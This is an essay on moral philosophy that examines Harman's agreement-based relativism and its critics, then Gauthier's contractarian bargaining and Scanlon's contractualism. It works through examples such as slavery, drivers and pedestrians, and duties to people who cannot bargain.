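Harman asked readers to imagine intelligent visitors from outer space who care nothing about human life and happiness. The fact that an action would injure us gives them no reason to avoid it. We would fight them and think of them as terrible enemies, but Harman found it odd to say that it would be wrong of them to attack. He thought the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else, and whose job is to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. An argument that he shouldn't do it "would merely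 amuse him". Harman concluded that it would be a misuse of language to say that the employee ought not to kill Ortcutt, because saying so implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agreed that the remark would be odd but thought it merely pointless, not senseless. It is senseless to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car can't act on reasons, but the killer can. If someone told him that he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt, he would understand and agree, and if that sentence makes sense, so should its denial. It may even be useful to say it to somebody else. Lomasky imagines a listener who hates murder but wonders whether the killer is bound by the contract he accepted. Telling this listener that the killer ought not to do it would help answer a question that troubles him.

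Lomasky seems to be right about the language, but Harman also had an argument about reasons. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman proposed that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or a defect such as irrationality or mental illness. So the rule about giving way still applies to a driver who rejects it only because he thinks pedestrians can always jump clear. But Harman suspected that some professional killers know all the facts, reason well and still don't accept the demand not to kill, in which case the demand doesn't apply to them.

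In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman described students' responses to a similar case in which invulnerable Martians have "no reason whatsoever" to spare human beings. Some students say immediately that it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm people. Others say it would be wrong, but take it back when Harman points out that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third kind of student protests that she thought he meant no *selfish* reason, and can't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. These exchanges are weak evidence about what people generally believe, since Harman gave no numbers and some students changed their answers while their professor was questioning them. But the third student has identified the main disagreement, which is whether someone can have a moral reason unconnected to anything he cares about.

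### Why harming seems worse than not helping

Harman's main evidence that morality rests on agreement was a common belief about doctors. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to give organs to five others who would otherwise die, although they also think the doctor should save as many patients as possible. They evidently regard the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. This is puzzling if moral feelings come from sympathy, since there are five people to sympathise with on one side and only one on the other.

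Harman explained the belief that harming someone is worse than failing to help them as the result of bargaining between people with different amounts of power and wealth. Suppose a rule against harm saves each person 5 a year in injuries and losses, but each person loses 1 in opportunities to take advantage of others. Rich and poor both gain 4, so both can accept the rule. Now suppose a strong rule of mutual aid requires people to help whenever their help does more good than they give up by helping. A poor man might receive help worth 6 a year and give up 1 to help others, while a rich man receives help worth 1 and gives up 4. The rich man would lose 3 a year, so he holds out for a weaker rule. This bargaining can happen without explicit negotiation, because people form intentions that depend on what others will do in return and adjust them until they fit together.

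Harman thought bargaining also explains why people believe they have a right to defend themselves. Following Thomas Hobbes, he argued that hardly anyone can sincerely intend not to resist if society later tries to kill them, because people know they would resist when the time came. So hardly anyone can agree not to resist, in Harman's sense of agreeing.

Lomasky asked why the rich would accept even a weak duty to help, if they expect to give more than they get. A fairly good answer is that a rule covering only emergencies, and requiring only help that is easy to give, may benefit everyone, since even a rich man can collapse in the street.

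An objection that Lomasky takes from Christopher New is more difficult. A man who is poor but strong has little to fear from a rich but weak neighbour and a lot to gain by robbing him, so a rule against harm is a bad bargain for the strong man. Harman replied that "The rich can afford armies", so wealth and strength go together. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, answered that the poor usually outnumber the rich, and that numbers are also a source of strength. The balance between these kinds of power differs from society to society, so it is hard to see why the bargain should be the same everywhere.

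Lomasky also pointed out that the theory has trouble with Harman's own example. The rich and the poor are about equally likely to need a new organ, so they should find it easier to agree about redistributing organs than about redistributing money. Someone who didn't know which of the six patients she would be would have a one-in-six chance of living if the doctor refused to operate and a five-in-six chance if he operated. Harman could answer that nobody can sincerely intend to lie still when the doctor comes for her. But this explains only why the healthy patient may resist, whereas most people think the doctor shouldn't try to operate. Infants are another problem because they can't bargain, yet people regard killing them as a serious harm.

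Lomasky suggested a competing explanation, that people have rights, of the kind Locke described, which protect them in leading their own lives. A person can plan her life to avoid violating anyone's rights, but she can't predict how often others will need her help, and a strong duty to help would make her goals constantly give way to theirs. Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, replied that relativism provides the only plausible foundation for such rights. Lomasky objected that people have natural rights simply because they are people, whereas a right based on an agreement holds only among those who made it. He admitted, though, that he hadn't shown that such natural rights exist.

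Bargaining may still be part of the history of the belief that harming is worse than not helping. But, as Lomasky observed, someone who learned that she held this belief only because the rich had refused to concede more might well give it up. Harman replied that this reaction assumes that relativism is false. It does, but he was offering the belief as evidence for relativism, so he can't ask people to accept relativism first in order to keep it.

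### Does taking part amount to a promise?

A person who has gone along with a group's rules for years may seem to have promised the others to keep following them. If she has, she should follow them even after she stops wanting to. Locke explained political obligation in a similar way in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), arguing that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country's territory tacitly consents to obey its government while there, even if he only lodges there for a week or travels on the highway.

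Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that people can consent only to something they believe depends on their choice. Those born under an established government usually think that they owe it allegiance by birth. Many also have no real choice about staying, such as a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. It would be absurd to say that this man consents to the captain's authority by remaining on board. Hume thought that real consent was the best foundation for government, but that it had very rarely existed.

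The same reply applies to everyday rules. If a pedestrian has to cross the road to get to work, waiting for the cars every morning doesn't mean she has agreed that vehicles should go first. A woman who joins a weekly card game and could easily stop going has come much closer to agreeing to its rules.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1955 that such duties may come from fairness rather than consent. When people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who have benefited owe them the same restraint. Rawls later developed this *principle of fair play*. It explains why one of Hume's farmers would wrong his neighbour by accepting help with his harvest and then not helping in return, even if he never promised anything.

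Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't create duties for others just by giving them benefits. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day to entertain each other. Nozick thought that a man who had enjoyed listening needn't give up a day when his turn came, since he might have preferred to have neither the entertainment nor the work. Rawls's mature version of the principle avoids this result, because it applies only when an arrangement is just and a person has voluntarily accepted its benefits. But then it can't explain every duty to follow shared rules, because people can't easily refuse the benefits of living among neighbours who don't steal, as a farmer can refuse help with his corn.

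Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues, in *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, offer a narrower argument that conventions produce real agreements. They note that a driver doesn't seem responsible for what strangers expect of him, since he did nothing to cause their expectations. But they argue that, in some contexts, people naturally understand silence as confirming what others expect. If these people also all value not being hostile to one another, their silence is a tacit agreement. This doesn't require a promise. Someone who gives a friend permission to do something has made an agreement and must not get in the way, though he has promised nothing. The argument works well for Ana's friends, any of whom could say that they treat plans as provisional. It is less convincing where speaking up would hurt the speaker or do no good, as it would for Hume's sleeper.

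### Must people already have a duty to keep agreements?

William Godwin, in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), pointed out that the theory of an original contract relies on a duty to keep promises, and concluded that promises can't be the foundation of morality. Hume likewise based the duty to keep promises on the needs of society. A theory that bases all duties on agreement seems to need at least one duty that comes before any agreement.

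Harman replied that the objection treats agreeing as a ritual, like signing a paper or saying "I promise". In his sense, to agree is to intend to do one's part if others do theirs, and someone who intends to do something is already motivated to do it. He gave a similar answer to the objection that agreements made under threat aren't binding. He argued that the rule that forced promises don't count is itself part of what people have tacitly agreed to, so it needn't come from an earlier morality.

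This explains why people who have agreed usually do their part, but it is less successful at explaining why they would be wrong to stop. When the lunch invitation arrives, Ana probably still has her general intention to keep her word and is only tempted to make an exception, so Harman can say she ought to go with Ben. But suppose she thinks it over and gives up the intention altogether. On Harman's account she has left the agreement, and unless her change of mind rests on some mistake, it is no longer true that she ought to go with him. Yet it seems she can't end her duty this way, any more than she could by warning Ben that she doesn't feel bound. Harman could accept this consequence of his account, as he did for the killer, but it is much harder to believe about a friend.

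### Must people already have values to bargain?

Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that people could invent football without already having the concept of football, but couldn't negotiate a morality without already being able to judge things good or bad. Paul Boghossian, in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, compares this to W. V. Quine's argument that people couldn't have created logic by convention, because they would have needed logic to apply the convention. Boghossian, himself a critic of relativism, thinks this objection to Harman fails.

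He replies that people can establish a norm without stating it. They can punish those who do a certain thing, teach children not to do it, and encourage anger towards anyone who does. He points out that Lewis's conventions of language must have begun in a similar way. Boghossian argues that even if people did need the concept of *wrong* beforehand, they could understand that it is used to criticise and blame without any view about which acts deserve blame. And if evolution had given everyone some of the same moral beliefs, this wouldn't show that the beliefs were objectively true.

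Hume's farmers support Boghossian's reply, since each can teach the other to return help by withholding his own. Anger at a neighbour who stays at home may still involve a moral judgment, though, because a person who resents an action usually thinks that someone has wronged him. But the objection is stronger against Harman's explanation of what people believe now. As Lomasky noted, real people bring moral convictions to any negotiation and try to get the others to accept them. A rich man who already believes that he should help the poor won't bargain like one who cares only about his money.

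### Cruel conventions

Some critics worry that if duties come from agreement, a cruel agreement will create duties to be cruel. Part of this worry comes from confusing Harman's view with a simpler relativism, which Kagan describes in *Answering Moral Skepticism* as holding, roughly, that people ought to follow the code of their society. For Harman, a person's duties depend on whether they share the intentions behind the code. A slave who obeys only because he fears the whip hasn't agreed to anything in Harman's sense, so the agreement gives him no duty to obey.

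The slave-owner's duties are a harder question. Harman considered a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but other parts of the shared morality count against it. People may believe, for example, that nobody should treat a human being like an animal, and avoid the conflict by pretending that slaves are less than human. The owners' own principles imply that they should free their slaves even before anyone exposes this myth, because people can share an agreement without recognising everything it implies.

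Criticism of this kind can correct false beliefs, point out contradictions, and challenge distinctions that seem arbitrary. Harman thought that the wish for a coherent set of attitudes puts constant pressure on people to extend their moral concern, and that it had helped to change attitudes to foreigners and to infanticide. He explained concern about cruelty to animals in the same way, since nobody has bargained with animals. But he added that this concern remains weak and inconsistent because people's desires and their reluctance to change work against the wish for coherence.

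Harman then imagined a slave society whose shared morality contains nothing that counts against slavery. He thought this unlikely, because treating people differently according to their birth is already somewhat arbitrary. But if the owners' desires and habits outweighed their wish to be consistent, they might have no reason to change. Harman held that we could still call their society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but that we couldn't properly say it was morally wrong *of the owners* to keep slaves.

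Harman gives up a criticism of slavery that many people would want to make, though he doesn't endorse slavery. A slave who tells his owner "You ought to free me" may be saying something false. Comparing the two moralities doesn't help much either. In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, Stephen Stich reports Harman's seminar view that one moral framework can be better than another only relative to some framework, and the owners' framework may be the best by its own standards. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, by contrast, the question would be whether the slaves could reasonably reject the principles behind the arrangement, whatever the owners intended.

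Harman described another way slaves can change the agreement. Unlike animals, they can organise and threaten to rebel, which may give the owners a self-interested reason to accept a new agreement that includes the slaves. But if the slaves are too few or too scattered to have the power to make that threat credible, they have to rely on their owners' wish to be consistent, which in Harman's example wasn't strong enough.

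## What people would agree to: Gauthier and Scanlon

The slaves in Harman's example were too weak to make their owners bargain with them. Theorists of hypothetical agreement try to stop people's duties from depending on who had power at the time. They can specify that nobody uses threats or lies. They can also ask what strangers who have never dealt with each other, such as the driver and the pedestrian, would agree to, and they don't have to show that Hume's poor peasant ever consented to anything.

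What people would agree to depends on who we imagine them to be and what they want. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier imagined self-interested people bargaining for mutual advantage, which makes him a contractarian. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist, imagines people who want to be able to justify their conduct to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces Gauthier's approach to Hobbes and Scanlon's to Kant. Both philosophers were asking what morality requires. *Resource rational contractualism* discusses a separate question, whether people's minds work by looking for such agreements.

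### A bargain among self-interested people

In a 1967 article, Gauthier examined the thesis that morality is a system that benefits everyone if everyone follows it, even though following it requires some people to act against their own advantage. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to explain why a self-interested person would follow such a system, without assuming that anyone already cares about morality.

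The people in Gauthier's bargain know their own talents and possessions. Each wants to satisfy their own preferences as far as possible and takes no interest in how the others do. This last assumption gives people some protection because, as Gauthier warned, affection becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to put up with arrangements they would otherwise find too burdensome. Susan Dimock adds that many cultures train women from childhood to put other people's well-being first, so a bargain that counted those preferences would give women less. But real people do care about each other, as Donald Hubin points out, and they may not be willing to keep terms designed for people who don't.

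Gauthier thought that self-interested people would not need morality in an imaginary, perfectly competitive market. According to economic theory, when each person in such a market pursues his own gain, nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Chiotis, in *Morals by Convention*, explains that this result requires, among other things, that no exchange affects outsiders. Driving does not meet this condition, since it endangers people who get nothing from the journey. Hume's farmers fail to gain because they face a prisoner's dilemma. In situations like these, people who pursue only their own interests end up worse off than they need to be, so they have a reason to agree to limit that pursuit.

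### The starting point

What people get from a bargain depends on what they would have without it. Suppose a master gets 5 from a slave's forced labour and the slave gets 0, while free cooperation would produce 10 for them to share. If they split the gain of 5 equally, the master ends up with 7.5 and the former slave with 2.5. If the bargain instead starts from what they would have had living apart, say 1 each, cooperation gains them 8, and an equal split of that gain leaves each with 5.

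Gauthier thought a bargain that started from slavery wouldn't last. He told a story in which masters offer to abolish slavery on terms that still favour the masters. The slaves have good reason to accept anything that improves their lives. But once they are free, they have no reason to keep giving their old masters the larger share.

He therefore limited the starting point with a rule he called the *Lockean proviso*. Nobody may improve his position by making someone else worse off, unless he would otherwise become worse off himself through dealing with that person. The rule removes the advantage the master gained by force. It allows advantages that come from talent, so a skilled surgeon can still bargain for more than an unskilled labourer.

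Many critics suspect that the proviso is itself a moral principle, which would defeat Gauthier's purpose of deriving morality from rational self-interest. But a contractarian can hardly do without something like it. If people could bring any advantage to the bargain, the result would be what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage".

Gauthier argued that self-interested people would accept the proviso because they want an agreement that others will keep. This works only if people with a grievance are able to abandon the agreement. Former slaves who would starve without the master's land, or whom he could easily enslave again, might keep to a bad bargain for generations. The proviso protects them, but a self-interested master has little reason to accept it.

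### Dividing ten hours

Even a fair starting point doesn't settle what people would agree to. Suppose two musicians, Lucia and Omar, can use a church hall for ten hours a week, but only if they agree on how to divide the time. They practise separately. Lucia could use all ten hours, but Omar has only six hours free. Each of them values every hour of their own practice equally.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If Omar gets y hours, the product is y × (10 − y), which is largest when y is 5, so each gets five hours. Omar's limit of six makes no difference because he gets fewer than that.

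Gauthier proposed a different rule, *minimax relative concession*. Each person begins by claiming the most he or she could get, which is ten hours for Lucia and six for Omar. There aren't sixteen hours to give out, so they have to make concessions. A person's relative concession is the fraction of the claim that he or she gives up, and the rule selects the division in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Here that happens when the two concessions are equal, so that each gets the same fraction, k, of what he or she claimed:

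10k + 6k = 10, which means k = 0.625.

Lucia gets 6.25 hours and Omar gets 3.75.

| Lucia's hours | Omar's hours | Product of gains | Lucia gives up | Omar gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 50% | 17% |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 23.4 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Lucia can object to equal hours because she would give up half of her claim while Omar would give up only a sixth of his. Omar can reply that he was never going to get all six of his free hours, so it is odd that having only six should reduce his share. If he changed jobs and had ten free hours, Gauthier's rule would raise his share from 3.75 to 5, while Nash's would leave it at 5. Both complaints are sensible, and knowing that Lucia and Omar are rational and self-interested isn't enough to predict which of them would give way.

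"What they would agree to" therefore has no definite answer until someone chooses a bargaining rule. Both rules also treat the bargainers symmetrically, so swapping their names doesn't change the outcome. John Thrasher argues that contractarians aren't entitled to even this assumption, because it is substantive, but Johanna Thoma has defended such assumptions.

In 2013 Gauthier revised part of the theory. He stopped describing the problem as a bargain and instead described the parties as cooperators who don't want to leave any possible benefit unused. He argued that they should choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. A person's proportionate gain is what they gain from cooperating divided by the most they could have gained. For Lucia and Omar this still gives 6.25 and 3.75 hours, so Omar's complaint remains.

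In practice, two people sharing a hall would probably follow whatever custom they were used to, such as equal shares. If they did, convention would settle a question that Gauthier wanted rational agreement to settle.

### When a disposition to cooperate pays

Even if Lucia and Omar agree, either of them may still gain by cheating. Hume's sensible knave would cheat if he was unlikely to be caught.

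Gauthier answered the knave by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what benefits him most at the time. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise looks after herself. Gauthier argued that people are *translucent*, meaning others can't read their characters perfectly but can do better than guess. The knave may never be caught cheating, but if people sense what he is like, they won't make agreements with him.

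Whether this works depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose someone who exploits a cooperative partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if neither does, each gets 1/3. Suppose also that half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward ones. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one wrongly trusts him, and he realises this and exploits her. In all other cases, neither cooperates.

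A constrained maximiser can count on 1/3 from not cooperating. Half the time she meets someone like herself, and with probability p she gains an extra 1/3. The other half of the time she meets a straightforward maximiser, and with probability q she loses 1/3. Her average is

1/3 + (p − q)/6.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3. Half the time he meets a constrained maximiser, and with probability q he gains an extra 2/3. His average is

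1/3 + q/3.

Let p be the chance that constrained maximisers recognise each other, and q the chance that they are deceived by the others. Constrained maximisers do better when (p − q)/6 is greater than q/3, which means when p is more than three times q. If p is 80% and q is 20%, they average about 0.43 and the others 0.40. If q is 30% instead, the others do better, averaging about 0.43 to the constrained maximisers' 0.42.

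The requirement also depends on the proportion of cooperators in the population. If that proportion is r, p must be more than (1 + 1/r) times q. This means p must be more than about 2.1 times q if nine people in ten are cooperators, and more than eleven times q if only one in ten is. A lone cooperator among knaves gains nothing from her disposition.

Koons (1994) states the conditions more generally. Everyone must be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice, and each person must have a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of person the others are. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the calculation treats the number of cooperators as fixed, although that number depends on people's decisions if everyone is choosing what kind of person to be. Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to one person who joins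 a population of simple rule-followers. This seriously limits a theory about what rational people would do together, though the one-person case describes quite well the position of a child or a newcomer in a society that already has conventions.

The calculation also uses averages, and some people lie better than others. Suppose cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and most knaves deceive them 20% of the time, but one gifted knave deceives them 40% of the time. He averages about 0.47, more than the 0.43 the cooperators get. So Gauthier has a good answer to most knaves, but not to the careful and talented one who troubled Hume.

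Another difficulty is that it can be rational to have a disposition but not to act on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates Gauthier's claim that acquiring the cooperative disposition is rational, because it brings the greatest benefit a person can realistically get, from his further claim that acting on it is rational too. Similarly, a shopkeeper known for chasing every thief, whatever the danger, may prevent a lot of theft, but if someone takes a chocolate bar anyway, it would still be foolish to chase him into traffic.

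Ana's friends include her in their plans because she is the sort of person who turns up, so she has a self-interested reason to be that sort of person. But that doesn't obviously give her a self-interested reason to miss lunch this afternoon if Ben would never find out why she hadn't come. Gauthier replied that someone with this disposition no longer reasons by asking which act benefits her most. Michael Moehler objects that this makes practical reasoning itself moral, when the theory was supposed to derive morality from non-moral reasoning.

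### Scanlon: principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon assumes that moral people want to be able to justify themselves to others for its own sake, and he doesn't try to persuade the knave. Gauthier's bargainers want to justify themselves only to get cooperation. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for governing behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. He assumes that the people concerned are well informed, under no pressure, and looking for principles they can all accept.

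The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that we test a principle by asking what burden it would impose on each person, and what burdens the alternatives would impose on others. A reasonable person withdraws her objection to a principle when she sees that every alternative would burden someone else more than the principle burdens her. In the case of the hall, Lucia couldn't object to equal hours simply because she had claimed more. She would have to say what she needs the extra time for, and listen to what Omar would lose if she had it.

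Complaints against a principle can be about things other than well-being. Suppose a lawn will survive if 90% of people keep off it, and a principle lets only the members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. Others can reject this principle even if the only alternative is that nobody walks on the grass, because the principle gives people privileges on the basis of race. But a complaint must be one that people in a given position generally have reason to make, so someone with very unusual tastes can't veto a principle that suits everyone else.

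The complaints must also be ones that individuals make on their own behalf. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, explains that people's interests matter in this theory because they give individuals grounds for rejecting principles, not because they contribute to a total. A million people with slight headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's agony. This is one of the theory's main attractions, but it causes difficulty when the number of people affected seems to matter.

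Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same complaint about being left to drown. Tossing a coin would give each an equal chance, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five. Some contractualists argue that one of the five could object to a coin toss on her own behalf. A toss would be fair if there were one swimmer on each rock, so still tossing a coin when she is added to one side treats her as though she made no difference.

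This reply works only when the complaints are equally strong. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person called Blue who, like a million other people, will die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue live to 70, or let all of them, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only five under the first. Comparing complaints one at a time therefore favours Blue, which Parfit thought was clearly the wrong answer. He recommended combining people's complaints and giving more weight to the complaints of people who are worse off. Other contractualists would rather accept the result about Blue, because they fear that adding complaints together would let the many make extreme demands on the few.

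Existing conventions matter to Scanlon because they change what people can reasonably object to. Suppose a junction could acceptably give priority either to the first driver to arrive or to the driver coming from the right. Until drivers generally follow one of these rules, nobody can complain when someone doesn't follow it. Once they do, a driver who ignores the rule because he is in a hurry endangers people who were relying on it, and they can reject any principle that would let him do so. Under what Scanlon calls the Principle of Established Practices, when several principles would be acceptable and a community generally follows one, it is wrong to break that one merely for convenience.

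But a convention creates a duty only if it is acceptable. Slaves could reasonably reject a convention of returning runaways, so it creates no duty to comply, even though everyone around them follows it. Scanlon can therefore say that the owners in Harman's example act wrongly, even if none of their desires or habits gives them a motive to stop.

### The driver and the pedestrian

Gauthier's bargainers would start from what each gets at crossings without an agreement, which in the earlier example averages 0.8 per meeting. A rule that prevents collisions gives them 2 to share. Nash's and Gauthier's bargaining rules both divide this equally, as "first to arrive" does on average. The pedestrian would refuse "vehicles always go first" because it would give her 0, less than she gets without an agreement.

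But if the driver's car protects him so well that he can push ahead safely whatever she does, he already gets 2 without an agreement, and she has nothing to offer him. Gauthier would have to rely on the proviso to keep the driver from gaining a bargaining advantage from his power to injure her. The proviso, though, lets someone make another person worse off to avoid becoming worse off himself, and a driver who waits is slightly worse off than he would have been on an empty road. Gauthier surely didn't mean that the driver may kill her to save a few seconds, but the proviso as stated doesn't limit how much harm a person may do to avoid a small loss.

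Nicholas Southwood objects more generally to theories that base morality on self-interest. On such theories, he argues, a driver who runs someone over has reason to be annoyed with himself for acting irrationally, but no reason to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the proviso and the bargain already take some account of other people's concerns, and that Gauthier expected people who live by the agreement to develop moral feelings. Hume gave a similar account of how people come to disapprove of injustice. Such accounts explain how the driver might come to feel guilty, but it is less clear that they show he should.

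Scanlon's theory deals with the case more directly. A principle that let drivers carry on would lead to the pedestrian's death, while one that required them to brake would delay the driver by a few seconds, so he can't reasonably reject the requirement to brake. It makes no difference whether she could retaliate or whether she ever drives. When both have time to stop, who goes first matters less, and local convention can settle it, provided that people on foot couldn't reasonably reject that convention.

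Risk is harder for Scanlon to deal with. Suppose that a careful driver hits and kills Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life, and nobody is at fault. In a large city, some such accidents are bound to happen. After the accident, Bob has a stronger complaint against allowing cars than anyone has against banning them, since an early death is worse than being unable to drive. If his complaint counts, driving is wrong, and so is nearly everything else that carries a risk.

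Scanlon at first favoured judging principles by how things turn out, but he and most other contractualists now give at least some weight to how things look beforehand. Before the accident, Bob faced a tiny risk of death and could expect large benefits, so he couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allows careful driving. The principle is harder to justify to someone who lives near a road but wants nothing to do with cars. The best answer is probably that this person also benefits from a general principle that lets people pursue their own goals at a small risk to others.

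Looking only at the risks beforehand isn't always satisfactory either. Frances Kamm imagines a city that lets its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. She also imagines a city that forbids ambulance drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people would accept the speeding but not the rule against braking, although each policy kills one person to save five. This suggests contractualists should take account of both the risk beforehand and the particular person in danger.

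Combining the two has its own problems. Sophia Reibetanz describes a hundred workers in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Another person, Z, can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia in doing so. If Z does nothing, one worker will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has only a 1% chance of being that person, so each worker's risk amounts to a tenth of what Z would suffer. Z therefore seems to have the strongest complaint, yet most people would think Z ought to disarm the mine.

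### Why an agreement nobody made should bind

Hume pointed out that people today aren't bound by what their ancestors agreed to. In 1975 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem about hypothetical agreements, which he argued aren't agreements at all. If a neighbour would have sold his bicycle for $50 last week, but nobody asked him, that doesn't oblige him to sell it for $50 today.

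Gauthier could accept that an imaginary bargain doesn't bind anyone the way a contract does, because he used the bargain to discover what rationality requires. He argued that rational people keep certain terms because they would do worse without them.

But this reply exposes a gap between the parts of his theory. The argument about constrained maximisers shows, at most, that people benefit from keeping agreements with others who will keep them too. Those others are following the rules of an actual society, which may differ from the rules imaginary bargainers would choose. If Omar's town always divides shared rooms equally, he gains little by offering Lucia the 6.25 hours that Gauthier's formula gives her. And if the town has an unfair rule, following it may well be in his interest too.

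Chiotis tries to close this gap by replacing the single bargain with conventions that grow out of repeated dealings and help people learn whom they can trust. This makes it more realistic to suppose that people know each other's dispositions, but it also makes morality depend on local history. Chiotis accepts this, and holds that a society with the death penalty is as just as one that punishes every crime with a short prison term. The account therefore offers little help to someone who turned to hypothetical agreement to criticise unfair conventions.

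Scanlon answers Dworkin differently. He holds that an act is wrong because nobody could justify it to everyone it affects, and that imagining people trying to agree is a way to find out whether anyone could. He doesn't claim that people have to obey a principle because they would have signed it. The neighbour may well have good reason to keep his bicycle, whatever he would have said last week.

Critics can object that this answer makes the agreement unnecessary. If a person can reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, we must already know which acts are wrong before we can use the theory. Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" doesn't count as a complaint against a principle. People have to say what the principle would do to them or how it would treat them, and only a comparison of their complaints settles which acts are wrong.

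That is persuasive in the case of the driver and the pedestrian, because we have to compare their complaints to settle the matter, but it is less persuasive in the case of torture. A utilitarian would say that the victim's suffering is what makes torture wrong, and that her ability to reject a principle permitting it adds nothing. Contractualists answer that torture is worse than an equally painful lightning strike because another person inflicts it. They may be right, but a utilitarian can explain the difference by the torturer's complete lack of benevolence.

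According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, contract theories are distinctive because their justification comes from agreement itself, or in Scanlon's case from the lack of rejection, rather than from some independent truth. The more a theory relies on people's reasons for agreeing, the harder it is to keep that feature.

### People who cannot bargain

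An infant can't negotiate, a dog can't understand a rule, and people born three hundred years from now can't do anything for anyone alive today. Some severely disabled people can't return the help they need. Most of us think we can still wrong many of them.

Gauthier's approach has trouble with all these cases, because self-interested people have no reason to make concessions to someone who can neither help nor threaten them. Hume had accepted much the same result for creatures too weak to resist. The proviso prevents a bargainer from profiting from past oppression, but it gives nobody a reason to provide care. Eva Kittay points out that the theory also tends to undervalue the needs of those who look after dependent people, because the people they look after aren't parties to the agreement.

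Contractarians have tried to include more people. Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people already contribute, or could with suitable arrangements, so everyone gains by including them. For those who can't, he proposes a social insurance scheme that guarantees decent care, since anyone might need it one day. But people who know they are healthy would want to pay less than people who already need care. They would agree to equal payments only if they didn't know their own condition, and Gauthier's bargainers do know it.

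Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that even people who depend heavily on others contribute to society by trusting those who care for them. Trust is valuable because people who trust each other spend less effort enforcing agreements. Still, it seems wrong for someone's protection to depend on their ability to offer trust, and some people are too disabled to offer it.

Animals can gain only indirect protection. A woman might refuse to make an agreement with her neighbours unless they promise not to harm her dog. On Andrew Cohen's version of the idea, they would then owe duties to the dog as well as to her. But this requires the bargainers to care about someone other than themselves, which Gauthier ruled out, and it would not protect a stray that nobody loved.

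Scanlon can include people with no bargaining power more easily than Gauthier can, because he asks whether we could justify a principle to them. On his account, a severely disabled person who can ask for a justification counts as much as anyone else. Scanlon suggests that we could imagine trustees who object on behalf of animals, and a trustee could presumably also speak for an infant or a person who can't reason.

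Scanlon's other suggestion about animals is that his theory covers only what people owe to one another, and that cruelty to animals is wrong in some further sense. He is honest here about the theory's limits. But a trustee speaking for a dog would object to cruelty because it hurts the dog, and a utilitarian will ask why the dog's pain isn't enough to explain why the cruelty is wrong.

Scanlon's test also covers future people. If a power station will leak radiation in two hundred years, we can ask whether those who fall ill could reasonably object to our building it, even though they can't do anything for us. Gauthier's bargainers would have no reason to consider them.

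The difficulty for Scanlon comes when our choices affect who will exist. In an example of Parfit's, a woman called Mary can have a child in winter who will suffer serious ailments but still have a life worth living. If she waits until summer, which is mildly inconvenient, she will have a different child without those ailments. It seems wrong not to wait. But if she doesn't wait, the winter child can hardly complain, since he would otherwise never have existed, and there is no summer child who could complain.

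Some contractualists reply that Mary fails to respect her future child, whoever that turns out to be. They still need to explain how this gives the winter child a complaint about his own treatment. Parfit proposed that people alive now could reject a principle on behalf of future well-being in general. That would condemn Mary's choice, but it would give up the idea that every complaint must come from someone the principle affects. The same problem arises on a larger scale if the present generation does nothing to prevent human extinction, because no future person would exist to object.

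## Duties that arise from expectations and joint commitments

Gauthier and Scanlon ask what people would accept under specified conditions. Ben's complaint against Ana seems simpler. She told him she would come, and he was counting on her. Several philosophers think such facts can create a duty without any imaginary agreement, although they disagree about which facts matter and why.

### Norms and beliefs about other people

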